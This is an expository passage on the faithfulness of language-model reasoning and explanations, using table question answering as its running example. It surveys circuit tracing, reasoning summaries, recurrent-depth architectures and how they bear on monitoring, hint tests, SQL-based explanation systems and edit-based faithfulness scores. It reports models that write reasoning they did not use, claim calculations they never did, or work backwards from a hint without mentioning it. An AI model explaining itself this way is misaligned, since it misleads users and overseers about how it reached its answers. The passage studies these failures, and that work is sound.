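With hint tests and reversed questions, researchers infer the hidden computation from changes in the answer. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) instead traces how the internal features of a model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, affect one another. When the model added 36 and 59, one path through the network estimated the sum while another computed its last digit, and the two combined to give 95 (Anthropic, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, 2025).

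When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the digits and carrying the 1. This explanation is plausible, and the method does give 95, but it isn't the method that the tracing showed. Anthropic suggests that the two differ because the model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to find its own way of doing it.

This evidence is more direct than that from a hint test, but much narrower. The model gave its explanation after answering, so the result isn't evidence about steps written before an answer. The tracing captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and understanding the result for a prompt of a few dozen words takes a few hours of human work, so the method isn't practical for a table question with a long reasoning trace.

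Anthropic also examined some reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. When a problem required the square root of 0.64, the model's internal activity included the intermediate step of finding the square root of 64, as it had written. When a problem required the cosine of a large number, the model sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no sign of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards to find steps that would lead to that answer. Whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation can therefore depend on whether it can do the calculation.

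Table systems often leave arithmetic to the model, as Chain-of-Table did with the airline passengers. If a user asked how the model did that subtraction, a description of ordinary subtraction would be mathematically correct but would give no evidence of how the model did it.

### Summaries in place of the reasoning

Users often can't read the raw chain of thought, because recent GPT, Gemini and Claude models typically show only a summary of it. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the raw text, because competitors can train cheaper models on it. Obscuring part of the reasoning makes such copying harder (Kahn, 2026, *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*).

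Summarizing the reasoning adds another stage at which the explanation can go wrong, as the separate explanation writer does in TART. Suppose the raw reasoning for the match question is "the user expects 4, and nobody scored against them in match 4, so I'll include it." A summary might read "Counted the matches in which the opponents failed to score," which omits the user's expectation as a reason for including match 4. When a summary leaves out the hint in a hint test, a researcher who sees only the summary can't tell whether the raw reasoning left it out too.

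Even professional testers don't always get to see a model's raw reasoning. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that evaluated Astra for OpenAI, had access to the model for three days and to its chain of thought for two of them. It compared Astra with the older GPT-5.5 because it couldn't see GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning.

Information in a model's reasoning can be missing from the answer a user reads. Using a simple keyword count, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of his models' reasoning traces but only about 28.6% of their final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets this gap as suppression, but it could also be ordinary brevity, since a final answer leaves out most of the working anyway. A final answer also isn't a summary of the reasoning, so these figures can't be applied directly to summaries.

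### More computation between the words

Some of a model's computation never becomes text, and the design of Astra drew attention to how much of it there might be. Kahn reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had used a method called recurrent depth, or looping, in part of the model. An ordinary model passes each token through its layers once, while a looped model feeds the output of a block of layers back into the same block for another pass, without writing anything in between. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model design, gives the example of Nanbeige4.2-3B, which runs its 22 layers twice. This makes it as deep as a 44-layer model without adding any parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

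OpenAI's researchers didn't deny the report. Kahn writes that Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, and several colleagues objected to the alarm and said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes a statement in which Pachocki put the depth of Astra's computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023. It also relays the argument that the difficulty of monitoring depends on total depth, so 32 layers run twice are no harder to monitor than 64 layers run once. On that view, Astra is not a sharp break from earlier models. The larger worry in the post, which several of the experts Kahn spoke to share, is that developers will use far more loops in later models.

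Looping therefore doesn't make Astra's written reasoning false, and Astra still writes it. Astra's performance without written reasoning is more telling evidence. OpenAI switched the reasoning off and found that Astra could complete a far wider range of tasks than earlier models, including ones that require a number immediately, with no room for working in the answer. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that models may now manage tasks about ten times as long as before without written reasoning, measured by how long the tasks take a person. OpenAI doesn't attribute this to looping, and has no current plans to let users switch the reasoning off.

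As language models become more capable, they can answer more table questions without writing out steps. A model that can count or compare a few dozen rows internally may still write tidy steps because it was trained to, and those steps may have nothing to do with its answer. A more capable model is more likely to write correct steps, but we can be less certain that it used them.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

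In hint tests, a trace counts as unfaithful if it leaves out a hint that changed the answer. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that such a trace may only be incomplete. Any readable account of a network's computation leaves things out, and leaving out one influence doesn't show that the written steps had no effect on the answer.

The match table illustrates the difference. Suppose the professor's hint leads a model to list matches 1, 3, 4 and 6, and the model counts the list and answers 4. The hint affected the answer through the list. Suppose another model lists matches 1, 3 and 6 but still answers 4 because of the hint. Neither trace mentions the hint, so both fail the test, although only the second model reached its answer without using its list.

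*Thought Branches* (2025) suggests several ways a hint might act through the reasoning steps. The hint might produce reasoning so illogical that the same model would reject it without the hint, add a slight bias that builds up over many sentences, or change only the start or the end of the trace. Researchers can tell these apart by restarting the model from different points in the trace and seeing how the spread of answers changes.

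Experiments by Zaman and Srivastava support the objection. They ran hint tests on three small open models, and in every setting at least 80% of the traces failed. When they replaced each failed trace with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a high of 60%. They also made the models unlearn individual steps of these traces. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the traces they could test this way contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it. In a further analysis, they found that part of a hint's effect could pass through the written steps even when the steps never mentioned the hint.

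So the steps in many of the failed traces did affect the answers. But the same figures also support the pessimists, because even in the setting with the 60% result, four answers in ten stayed the same when the whole trace was removed. Anthropic likewise noticed that traces that left out the hint had seldom helped its models reach their answers, though it also says that its questions were not hard enough to require written reasoning.

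Zaman and Srivastava also argue that a model that leaves the hint out of one trace may mention it if more traces are sampled. They generated 128 traces for each question and estimated the probability that at least one of *k* traces would mention the hint. With the professor's hint, the probability for Google's gemma-3-4b-it was close to 0.9 at 16 traces. It stayed below 0.5 for the other two models. Extra traces made almost no difference for hints hidden in metadata or in marks beside the answers. By Zaman and Srivastava's own reasoning, that looks more like real unfaithfulness than compression.

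The 0.9 figure can overstate how often a user would see the hint mentioned, because a user reads one trace, not 16. If each trace had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance that at least one of 16 did would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 0.89. A model could therefore score nearly 0.9 and still omit the hint from about seven in eight traces.

The objection is right that a hint test can't show whether the written steps affected the answer. Finding that out takes a different experiment, such as editing the steps. But the omission still matters, because a reader can't learn from the trace why match 4 is on the list.

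## Explanations that are executed to produce the answer

A designer can remove much of this uncertainty by having a program run the written steps and using its output as the answer. The steps then can't be irrelevant, because running them produces the answer. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) calls such a system faithful by construction.

### A translator and a solver

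In Lyu and colleagues' method, a language model first translates the question into a program with comments in ordinary English. A conventional solver, such as the Python interpreter, then runs the program. One of their questions is how many dozens of eggs Claire will eat in four weeks if she makes a three-egg omelette every morning. The model writes a line of Python for each quantity, and the last line divides the total number of eggs by 12. Python returns 7. Ordinary chain-of-thought gave 84, because the model didn't convert eggs into dozens. If the model had left out the division when writing the program, Python would also have returned 84, but anyone reading the program could have seen the omission.

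The guarantee covers only the step from the program to the answer. How the model came to write the program is still hidden. A University of Pennsylvania page about the method, also titled *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, lists the interpretability of the translation stage as the remaining challenge. The guarantee also doesn't cover the program's comments, because Python ignores them and nothing in the main experiments forces them to match the code.

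Some of the facts in a program may also come from the model. For example, to decide whether a pear would sink in water, the model writes densities of 0.6 g/cm³ for the pear and 1 g/cm³ for water, and a logic program compares the two. A reader can check the comparison, but the 0.6 came from the model's memory. A program that answers a table question can usually read its numbers from the table instead.

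*Logic-LM* (2023) uses the same approach for logic problems, but claims faithful reasoning only when the model has formulated the problem correctly. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, that condition is unnecessary, because an explanation of a wrong answer can still be faithful.

An explanation written as a program is guaranteed to produce the answer only if a real solver runs it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes two later methods, SymbCoT and FLARE, in which a language model acts as the solver or simulates the program's execution. The model can then output a result that the program would not have returned.

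The solver's output must also be the answer. The table system in *Agentic LLMs for Question Answering over Tabular Data* (2025) uses an SQL query only to fetch whole rows from a database, and a model then reads those rows and answers. *GRIPS* (2026) also runs an SQL query but takes its result as the answer, so a reader can get the answer by running the query again.

Lyu and colleagues found that their method did not generally reduce accuracy. With Codex, it beat ordinary chain-of-thought on nine of ten datasets, by an average of 4.4 percentage points on mathematical word problems and 18.1 on working out family relationships from short stories. Their best results added a vote over many sampled programs, which reintroduces a step that a single displayed program doesn't show.

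### How Plan-of-SQLs works

Text-to-SQL already meets this standard, but a single query for a hard question can be difficult to write and read. Plan-of-SQLs, which Nguyen and colleagues credit with "100% faithfulness", uses a series of small queries instead.

A language model called the planner reads the table and the question and writes a plan in ordinary English. Each step may contain at most one condition, involving at most one column or variable. The order of the steps matters because each step works on the table produced by the previous one. For example, if a question asks for the highest or earliest of something, the prompt instructs the planner to put the sorting step before the step that selects a row.

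In a second prompt, the model receives the current table, the type of data in each column and one step of the plan, and it writes an SQL query that performs the step. The database program SQLite runs the query, and the result becomes the current table for the next step. The last query returns the answer. For a TabFact statement, it typically returns "true" if a certain number of rows remain and "false" otherwise.

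The reader sees each step in English beside a highlighted copy of the table. To make the highlights, the system adds a column of row numbers before it runs a query and checks which numbers are left afterwards. It then searches the query text for column names. It colours the rows and columns involved yellow, and the cells that meet the step's condition green.

The flawed plan for the match question, which forgets to check that the team won, would run like this:

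| Step the reader sees | Query the system runs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Select the rows where goals against is 0 | `SELECT * FROM matches WHERE goals_against = 0` | Matches 1, 3, 4 and 6 |
| Count the rows | `SELECT COUNT(*) AS total FROM matches` | 4 |

(In the second query, `matches` is the four-row table that the first query returned.)

The answer is 4, which is wrong. In Chain-of-Table, the final model call could change that 4 to a 3 without leaving any record, but here the count is the last step, so the explanation is faithful. Readers can also see the mistake, because the highlighted table includes Match 4 with its score of 0–0 and no step mentions winning.

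A win means more goals for than against, but the rule forbids comparing two columns, so the planner has to repair the plan indirectly. It could first add a column for the goal difference and then keep the rows where it is above zero. It could also add the step "select the rows where goals for is above 0", because a team that scores and doesn't concede must have won. Either plan gives 3. The second is shorter, but it no longer contains the word "won", so the reader has to work out why the two conditions together amount to a win.

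Nguyen and colleagues' examples of errors are much like the flawed plan. In several, the planner left out a check on a player's name, a score or a year. When the system uses GPT-4o-mini, they attribute 95.4% of its wrong answers on TabFact and 75.5% on WikiTableQuestions to planning. A reader who compares the plan with the question should therefore be able to see most mistakes, but a reader who only checks that each step was carried out correctly will miss them.

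Splitting conditions into separate steps can cause an error. In one example, the planner selected two rows in separate steps when it needed both at once. Keeping only match 1 and then looking for match 3 in what remains leaves an empty table. The planner's prompt addresses this with a worked example that selects the rows where the name is "bob" or "charlie" in one step, which loosens the rule of one condition per step.

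### Testing the claim of 100% faithfulness

Nguyen and colleagues regard faithfulness as guaranteed, so they tested how useful the explanations were to readers and did not measure faithfulness. The guarantee has several gaps, most of which they acknowledge.

The clearest exception is the fallback in Plan-of-SQLs. If a query fails to run, the system gives the table and the question to a language model, which answers end to end. This happened for 3.16% of TabFact statements (about 64 of 2,024) and 13.58% of WikiTableQuestions questions (about 590 of 4,344). In these cases, any steps the system displays did not produce the answer.

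The reported accuracy includes the fallback answers. With GPT-4o-mini, Plan-of-SQLs got about 1,767 WikiTableQuestions questions wrong, and Nguyen and colleagues attribute 24.5% of those errors, about 433, to the fallback. If the 590 fallbacks come from the same runs, the other 157 or so gave the right answer. As a rough estimate, they would account for 3.6 points of the system's 59.32% accuracy, or about one in 16 of its correct answers.

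Nguyen and colleagues reply that other table systems use a fallback at similar rates. They propose checking each query against the table's columns and having the model rewrite any that fail. The guarantee would then cover more answers, but the check wouldn't catch queries that run but give the wrong result. *OraPlan-SQL* (Liu, Somayajula and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar system that won a competition on questions requiring arithmetic, common sense and hypothetical reasoning. More than 99% of the system's queries were valid, but only 55.0% of its answers to the English questions were correct.

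The reader sees only the sentences, but the database runs SQL queries that a language model wrote from them, and the two may also not match. Nguyen and colleagues left the SQL out because it overwhelmed people in their user studies. They argue that a step with a single condition leaves little or no room for a discrepancy, and report that they never found the translation to be the source of a wrong query. That finding can't include the invalid queries that trigger the fallback. Their error count also has only two categories, planning and fallback, so a query that ran but didn't match its sentence would have no category of its own.

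Even a simple, correct translation can give a wrong result because of how the data is stored. Suppose a step keeps the matches with an attendance above 4,000, and the model writes `WHERE attendance > 4000`. Matches 1, 3 and 5 qualify. But if the database has stored the figures as text because of their commas, it compares them character by character, and "4,100" comes before "4000" because a comma sorts before a zero. The query returns only match 3. The sentence describing the step still looks right, though the highlights would show a careful reader that 4,100 and 4,700 are missing. An optional view of the SQL would help people who can read it, without overwhelming everyone else.

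The choice of plan is also a black-box step. Suppose a user adds "I think it's 4", and that remark causes the planner to leave out the condition about winning. The two steps in the table above would still produce the answer, but neither would mention the remark. The explanation would therefore fail a hint test, even though the system ran every step it showed.

The planner can also see the table, so it could work out an answer first and then write steps that lead to it. For example, the step "Select the rows where match is 1, 3 or 6", followed by a count, returns 3. The database does the counting, but the model has already decided which matches qualify. Such a plan is close to Binder's extreme case, in which a program passes the whole question to a language model. A reader can still see that the step lists match numbers without giving a reason for them.

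Nguyen and colleagues reply to this objection that no AI system is completely interpretable. They say the model's internal process for writing the steps may be opaque, but the steps deterministically produce the answer and users can follow them. This is a reasonable defence of a narrower claim, that the explanation accurately describes what the database did. The explanation still doesn't show why the model chose those operations.

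The last gap is in FeTaQA, where answers are full sentences. SQL prepares the data, and a language model then writes the answer. Nguyen and colleagues say the explanations here are "no longer 100% faithful". They suggest linking the final text to the intermediate tables, which would help a reader check whether the tables support it. This would test grounding, but the model could still have based the answer on something else.

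The claim therefore holds for short answers when every query runs, but it covers only the part of the process from the first query onward. On WikiTableQuestions, at most 86.4% of the answers qualify.

### The cost in accuracy

Nguyen and colleagues compared Plan-of-SQLs with systems that use a language model for some of the work on the table or for the final answer. The models date from 2023 (GPT-3.5) and 2024 (GPT-4o-mini), so the scores say little about what any of these designs could achieve now:

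| System | TabFact, GPT-3.5 | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-3.5 | TabFact, GPT-4o-mini | WikiTableQuestions, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATER | 78.01% | 52.81% | 80.98% | 58.83% |
| Chain-of-Table | 80.20% | 59.90% | 84.24% | 55.60% |
| Binder | 79.17% | 56.74% | 84.63% | 58.86% |
| Plan-of-SQLs | 78.31% | 54.80% | 82.70% | 59.32% |

With GPT-3.5, Plan-of-SQLs was 1.9 points behind the best system on TabFact and 5.1 behind on WikiTableQuestions. With GPT-4o-mini, it was still 1.9 points behind on TabFact but came first on WikiTableQuestions, answering about 20 more questions correctly than Binder. It made about four model calls per question, far fewer than Nguyen and colleagues count for the other three systems.

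The WikiTableQuestions result depends on how the planner works. The 59.32% was achieved with a planner that writes one step and receives the resulting table before writing the next. When GPT-4o-mini wrote the whole plan in advance, accuracy was 48.90%, slightly below the 49.24% it achieved by answering directly. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a planner working in advance has to predict the intermediate tables and may get them wrong. Planning one step at a time keeps the guarantee intact because the database still runs every step, but it gives the planner more chances to choose steps that lead to a result it has already predicted.

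Nobody appears to have published a comparison of these four systems on 2026 models. The closest evidence is about how well newer models write SQL. *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?* (2026) reports that versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 wrote the right query 90–100% of the time for questions about whether something holds in every case, but at most 10% of the time for recursive queries, which build on their own earlier results. The models did better when they had a faulty query to repair. GPT-5.5 failed every attempt at one repair, possibly because it interpreted "consecutive months" differently from the people who wrote the reference answer. A visible step that stated the interpretation would let a user correct that kind of error, which better knowledge of SQL would not fix.

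Newer models do not always translate questions into SQL more accurately. In *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026), GPT-5.2 produced 190 wrong translations, compared with 78 by the much older GPT-4o, 50 by Claude Opus 4.6 and 15 by Gemini 3 Pro.

Models increasingly run code to answer questions about tables, but they don't necessarily return its output as the answer. *SleuthBench* (2026) tests frontier models such as Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on tables of 1,000 rows, which they can access only through a Python tool. The models write code, read the output and revise their approach before they answer. A record of that code is good evidence of what a model looked at. But when the model interprets the output to reach its answer, the record doesn't show how it did so.

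### Questions and tables that don't suit SQL

Nguyen and colleagues argue that a series of small SQL steps can express any question that has a definite answer in the table, because SQL can perform all the standard operations on tables, such as filtering, grouping and joining. They say SQL can't handle questions that ask for prose, such as a summary of the football clubs in Saint Petersburg, or questions that need outside knowledge, such as which university in a list is the oldest when the table doesn't give founding dates.

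Some questions that SQL can express are awkward to answer with a chain of steps that each replace the table. Suppose the question is what share of the team's wins came without conceding a goal. The team won four matches and conceded in one, so the answer is 75%. If the plan first keeps the wins and then keeps those with no goals against, it ends with three rows and no record of the original four. A workable plan has to mark the qualifying rows in a new column and average that column, which is harder to think of and to follow.

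SQL may not be the best language for the steps, either. Nguyen and colleagues prefer it to Python because a query states what the user wants without writing out loops, and because databases handle large tables efficiently. But their Python example uses basic loops, while Pandas, a widely used Python library for tables, can filter rows in one short line. On 145 questions in *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.545 with Python and 0.241 with SQL, and GPT-4o scored 0.303 with Python and 0.145 with SQL. The SQL had more syntax errors and more often used the wrong columns. The argument for faithfulness by construction applies equally to both languages, since it depends only on a program producing the answer.

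Messy tables are a more serious problem. Nguyen and colleagues used fairly clean benchmark tables, and they say that Plan-of-SQLs has no special handling for merged cells, nested headers or irregular formats. Zhang, Maekawa and Bhutani (2025), in *Same Content, Different Representations*, measured how much such irregularity matters by rewriting some columns of clean tables as sentences, so that each question had two versions of a table with the same information. In the match table, the two goals columns might become a single column with entries like "The team drew 0–0". A query could then no longer select the rows where `goals_against = 0`, because that column would not exist.

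| Method | Clean tables | Tables with sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Text-to-SQL | 69.14% | 38.65% |
| XiYan, which generates several SQL queries and picks one | 69.55% | 24.08% |
| Weaver, which mixes SQL steps and model steps | 62.19% | 57.70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering directly | 52.07% | 50.78% |

On the clean tables, the methods that get their answers from SQL were the most accurate, so a faithful explanation did not reduce accuracy. Just over half of the questions come from BIRD, a dataset that Zhang and colleagues describe as the best case for structured tables. When part of the data was written in sentences, the same methods were less accurate than a model that simply read the table.

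Plan-of-SQLs was not in this comparison, but it should have the same weakness, and its fallback would make the effect on explanations worse. When a query fails because it names a missing column, the system asks a language model for the answer. With messier tables, the steps would more often play no part in producing the answer. A query that searches the sentences for "0–0" or "–0" might run, but it could go wrong in more ways.

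Nguyen and colleagues suggest first cleaning the table with a tool such as NormTab. If a language model does the cleaning, a black-box step precedes the whole explanation, and every query could run correctly on a table in which the model had miscopied a score. *Weaver*, by Khoja, Gupta and colleagues, instead lets the plan call a language model for the steps that need one, such as interpreting text. Those steps are opaque, as in Binder, but the plan shows where they are.

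### Running code on a picture of a table

*ExpliCIT-QA* (Hormazábal Lagos, Bueno Sáez et al., 2025) answers questions about images of tables. A vision model first copies the table into rows and columns. A language model then writes a plan in English and turns it into Python, with up to three attempts if the code fails. Python runs the code to get the answer, and a separate model writes an explanation from the code. A user can inspect the copied table, the plan, the code and the explanation.

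In ExpliCIT-QA, the code is faithful by construction, but the final explanation isn't. Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues decided against reusing the plan as the explanation because the code doesn't always follow the plan closely. Writing the explanation from the code should bring it closer to what Python did. But the explanation still comes after the answer, as in TART, so a mistake in it doesn't change the answer. In Plan-of-SQLs, a sentence comes before its query, and the database runs the query the model wrote from that sentence. Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues leave measuring the fidelity of ExpliCIT-QA's explanations to future work.

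The record in their worked example may omit a step. The question asks for a company's net sales in North America in 2013, and the copied table gives "$44,517". The code returns a value only if the sales column contains numbers, and otherwise returns an empty string. The dollar signs and commas make the printed column text, so a reader who ran the published steps on the published table would get an empty string. The system reportedly answered 44517. Presumably something converted the text to numbers before the code ran, or the printed table differs from the one the system used.

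ExpliCIT-QA's accuracy was low on a benchmark of table images, averaging between 27.7% and 31.5% depending on the size of the language model, while a combination of GPT-4V and GPT-4 reached 60.7%. Much of the difference may be due to the models, since ExpliCIT-QA used small open ones with 4 to 14 billion parameters. It scored below 5% on true-or-false statements, far worse than guessing. Hormazábal Lagos and colleagues mainly blame errors in copying complex tables, but a score that low suggests that many outputs weren't in a form the scoring accepted. They note that exact-match scoring, which many question-answering evaluations use, treats a formatting difference like 44517 and $44,517 as a real error. This benchmark also offers looser scoring that normalizes answers first, but the rules vary across the benchmark.

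## Testing whether the answer follows edited steps

When a database runs the last step, the answer has to follow from the steps. When a language model gives the answer, as in Chain-of-Table or ordinary chain-of-thought, it may not. The most direct check is an intervention on the trace: keep the table and the question the same, change one of the steps, and see whether the answer changes to match. (Changing the table instead tests which cells the answer depends on.)

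Suppose a model answers the match question by listing the matches it has selected, 1, 3 and 6, and then giving their count, 3, as the answer. A researcher deletes match 6 from the list, so that the list now implies 2, and has the model answer again. If the model still answers 3, it isn't relying on the list and has probably used the table, which is still in its input. If it answers 2, the list affected the answer, though other things may have too. An answer of 5 would show that the edit changed the answer, but not that the model followed the list.

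*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) requires an edit to change a single claim, leave everything else alone and not give away the expected answer. These requirements are hard to meet when a trace ends with "which makes three". Deleting match 6 makes the trace contradict itself, but also changing "three" to "two" gives the model an answer it can copy without looking at the list. Traces that stop before the result, such as a set of rows or a query, are easier to edit fairly.

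### Early tests on chain-of-thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* described an early set of these tests in 2023. The researchers gave a 175-billion-parameter model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and altered its reasoning, which averaged about four sentences. In one test, they cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for the answer immediately. In another, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the original model continued from there.

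The reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. Without any reasoning, the model could already answer at least 82% of those science questions, compared with 28% of the algebra problems. However, answers could depend on the reasoning even when it barely improved accuracy. On a set of logic questions, it raised accuracy by only one percentage point, but the answers depended on it more than those in any other set except algebra.

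Larger models tended to depend less on their written reasoning. On seven of the eight sets, a 13-billion-parameter model changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. The researchers suspected that the larger model could often reach an answer without the reasoning. In addition problems, too, the written steps mattered less for larger models and for easier sums.

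These tests count any change of answer, even one that the edit doesn't imply. In one example, the model had to work out what percentage of a fictional people own at least four televisions. The inserted mistake led it to 6%, which wasn't one of the options, and it chose 4.67% instead. The mistake clearly had an effect, even though the model's choice didn't match the altered reasoning.

### Edits that imply a single answer

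Somov and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the steps into an answer. Every edit then implies exactly one new answer. They used four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Steps the model writes | Edit | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | A checklist of true-or-false items | Flip some items | 1,233 |
| AVeriTeC | Check a factual claim | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | Flip some answers | 178 |
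| TabFact | Check a statement about a table | A query | Change columns or operators | 1,252 |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a Python function returns | The value of each variable, line by line | Change a value | 788 |

One of the researchers' Python functions adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. Given an input of 3, the model writes in its trace that the variable `y` is 4 and predicts 8. If the researchers change `y` to 7, a model that uses its trace should predict 14, while a model that recomputes the answer from the function will still predict 8.

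For TabFact, the model writes its query in a small language that the prompt defines. If the statement were that the team won three matches without conceding a goal, the query could be:

`eq{count{filter_greater{filter_eq{all_rows; goals_against; 0}; goals_for; 0}}; 3}`

The query keeps the matches with no goals against, then narrows these to matches with at least one goal for, and checks that three remain. Changing `filter_greater` to `filter_greater_eq` also keeps the 0–0 draw, so the count becomes four and the query returns "false". A model that relies on the query should then answer "false", even though the statement is true.

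When the model's steps were wrong, Somov and colleagues replaced them with the right ones, which they call a correction. When the steps were right, the researchers introduced an error, which they call a counterfactual edit. For example, removing match 4 from a faulty selection would be a correction, and would change the implied answer from 4 to 3. Removing match 6 from a correct selection would be a counterfactual edit. In both cases, the researchers put the edited steps at the start of the model's reply, as if the model had written them, and it had to answer immediately.

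They then calculated two scores. Let *m* be the steps the model wrote, *y* its answer, and *C(m)* the answer that the rule gives for those steps. Let *m′* be the edited steps and *y′* the answer the model gives after seeing them. Over *N* questions, the scores are:

`F_ID = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y]`

`F_Strong = (1/N) Σ 1[C(m) = y and C(m′) = y′]`

The term `1[...]` is 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 when it doesn't. F_ID is therefore the share of questions on which the answer agrees with the model's own steps. F_Strong is the share on which the answer agrees with the steps both before and after the edit, so it can't be higher than F_ID. The difference between them is the share of questions on which the answer agrees with the original steps but not with the edited ones.

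Somov and colleagues tested 12 open models with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. Averaging their results over the 12 models gives:

| Dataset | Agreement before the edit (F_ID) | Agreement after the edit | Agreement both times (F_Strong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| AVeriTeC | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| TabFact | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| CRUXEval | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

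### Why agreement before an edit proves little

The largest model, Qwen3-235B, had the highest F_ID on the Python functions (0.74), but its F_Strong was only 0.16. In nearly four out of five cases where its prediction had matched its own trace, the two no longer matched after the edit. The model could work out both the trace and the prediction from the function, so the two would usually agree even if the prediction never depended on the trace.

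Similarly, a model that is good at both selecting the matches in a table and counting them directly will produce a list and an answer that agree, whether or not it used the list to get the answer.

The breakdown was smaller where the model needed the steps more. In RiceChem, the grade is the number of checklist items marked true, so it is hard to get the grade without the checklist. The strongest models lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points on this task. In AVeriTeC, models could judge 82% of claims correctly without writing a checklist, and the average loss was about 24 points.

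F_Strong averaged only 0.22 on TabFact, but most of the shortfall existed before any query was edited, since F_ID averaged only 0.29. When a verdict agreed with the model's own query, it also agreed with the edited query about three-quarters of the time. For Qwen3-235B, which did best with an F_ID of 0.66 and an F_Strong of 0.56, that rate was about 85%. Its answers mostly followed edits to table queries, even though they had mostly not followed edits to Python traces.

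Random guessing between "true" and "false" would agree with a working query half the time, so an F_ID of 0.29 suggests that many of the queries were too badly formed to run. The average score after the edit is also hard to interpret, because 0.48 is higher than 0.22 but about what random guessing would score.

### Corrections and counterfactual edits

Models generally followed counterfactual edits more often than corrections, most clearly on RiceChem and TabFact. This is unfortunate because people usually edit a system's steps to fix them. Somov and colleagues give the examples of a doctor correcting an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher adjusting a grading rubric. Both would expect the conclusion to change accordingly.

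However, corrections come up only where the model got the steps wrong, so those questions are probably harder than the ones they're compared with, and the model may also struggle to work out what the corrected steps imply. In one RiceChem example, Qwen-3 8B gave a grade of 6, although the printed checklist has only four items marked true. (Somov and colleagues describe the checklist as supporting a 6.) After they corrected the list to two true items, the model gave a grade of 2, so it followed the correction even though it hadn't followed its own checklist.

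A successful correction is also weaker evidence that the model used the steps. If a user removes match 4 from the selection and the answer changes from 4 to 3, the model may have counted the corrected list or reread the table, since both give 3. If a counterfactual edit makes the list give 2 while the table still gives 3, the answer shows which one the model followed.

### Tools, instructions and training

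Somov and colleagues tried three ways of getting models to follow their steps. In the most effective one, the model passes its steps to a software tool that applies the rule, and the tool's output becomes the answer. Across eight models and all four datasets, the gap between F_ID and F_Strong fell below 0.03 in most cases. It stayed large on RiceChem for two small models, Gemma-2 2B (0.26) and Falcon-3 3B (0.18), because they had trouble copying the checklist into the format the tool needed.

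The size of the improvement on AVeriTeC is uncertain. The paper's text reports a gap without the tool of 0.63 for Qwen-3 8B and 0.62 for Qwen-3 1.7B, but the main results table gives 0.41 and 0.17. The table's figures are more likely to be correct because they equal the difference between the F_ID and F_Strong scores in the same table. By those figures, the smaller model started with a much smaller gap, so the tool had less room to reduce it.

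The tool's success is also partly guaranteed by design. Because a program computes the answer, the model can fail the test only by passing on steps that differ from the ones it was shown, so the test mainly measures copying. Plan-of-SQLs has the same guarantee. This design makes the system more faithful but doesn't show that the model has become better at using its steps.

The improvement with the tool also doesn't show why the models failed without it. A model that reads an edited list of 14 matches and answers 15 may have ignored the edit or miscounted. Somov and colleagues interpret the improvement mostly as a sign that models found the rule hard to apply, but for the Python functions they conclude that capable models had been bypassing the trace. The tool both does the calculation and prevents the model from bypassing the steps, so either could explain the improvement. Hiding the table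 and asking the model to count the edited list would help distinguish them. A model that counts correctly without the table but gives the old answer when it can see the table is probably bypassing the list.

The tool reduced average accuracy on TabFact from 49% to 28%. Without it, a model that wrote a bad query could still give the right verdict by reading the table, whereas now a bad query leads to a wrong verdict or none. The same trade-off between accuracy and making the answer depend on the steps applies to Chain-of-Table, which lets a language model give the final answer.

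The second remedy was a stronger prompt. One version warned that someone might have altered the steps and told the model to trust them over the original material. A more forceful version called the steps "the ultimate truth". The effects were inconsistent. With the forceful version, Qwen3-235B's F_Strong rose from 0.70 to 0.86 on RiceChem but fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on AVeriTeC. On TabFact, the instructions made little difference to most models.

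Finally, the researchers trained two models on pairs of responses, one that followed the edited steps and one that kept the original answer, and rewarded them for preferring the first. This raised Qwen-3 8B's F_Strong from 0.52 to 0.73 on RiceChem. On TabFact, the model's accuracy at judging statements about tables rose from 46% to 79%, but its F_Strong rose only from 0.19 to 0.26, meaning it was only slightly more likely to follow its queries.

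### Letting the model continue after the edit

The models in these experiments had to answer immediately, so they could not first write an objection to an edit. Han and colleagues gave models that chance with RFEval, a benchmark of 7,186 questions, 939 of which are about whether a table from a scientific paper supports a claim. For every question, OpenAI's o3 model wrote a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. The researchers inserted this argument at the start of the tested model's reasoning, and the model continued from there.

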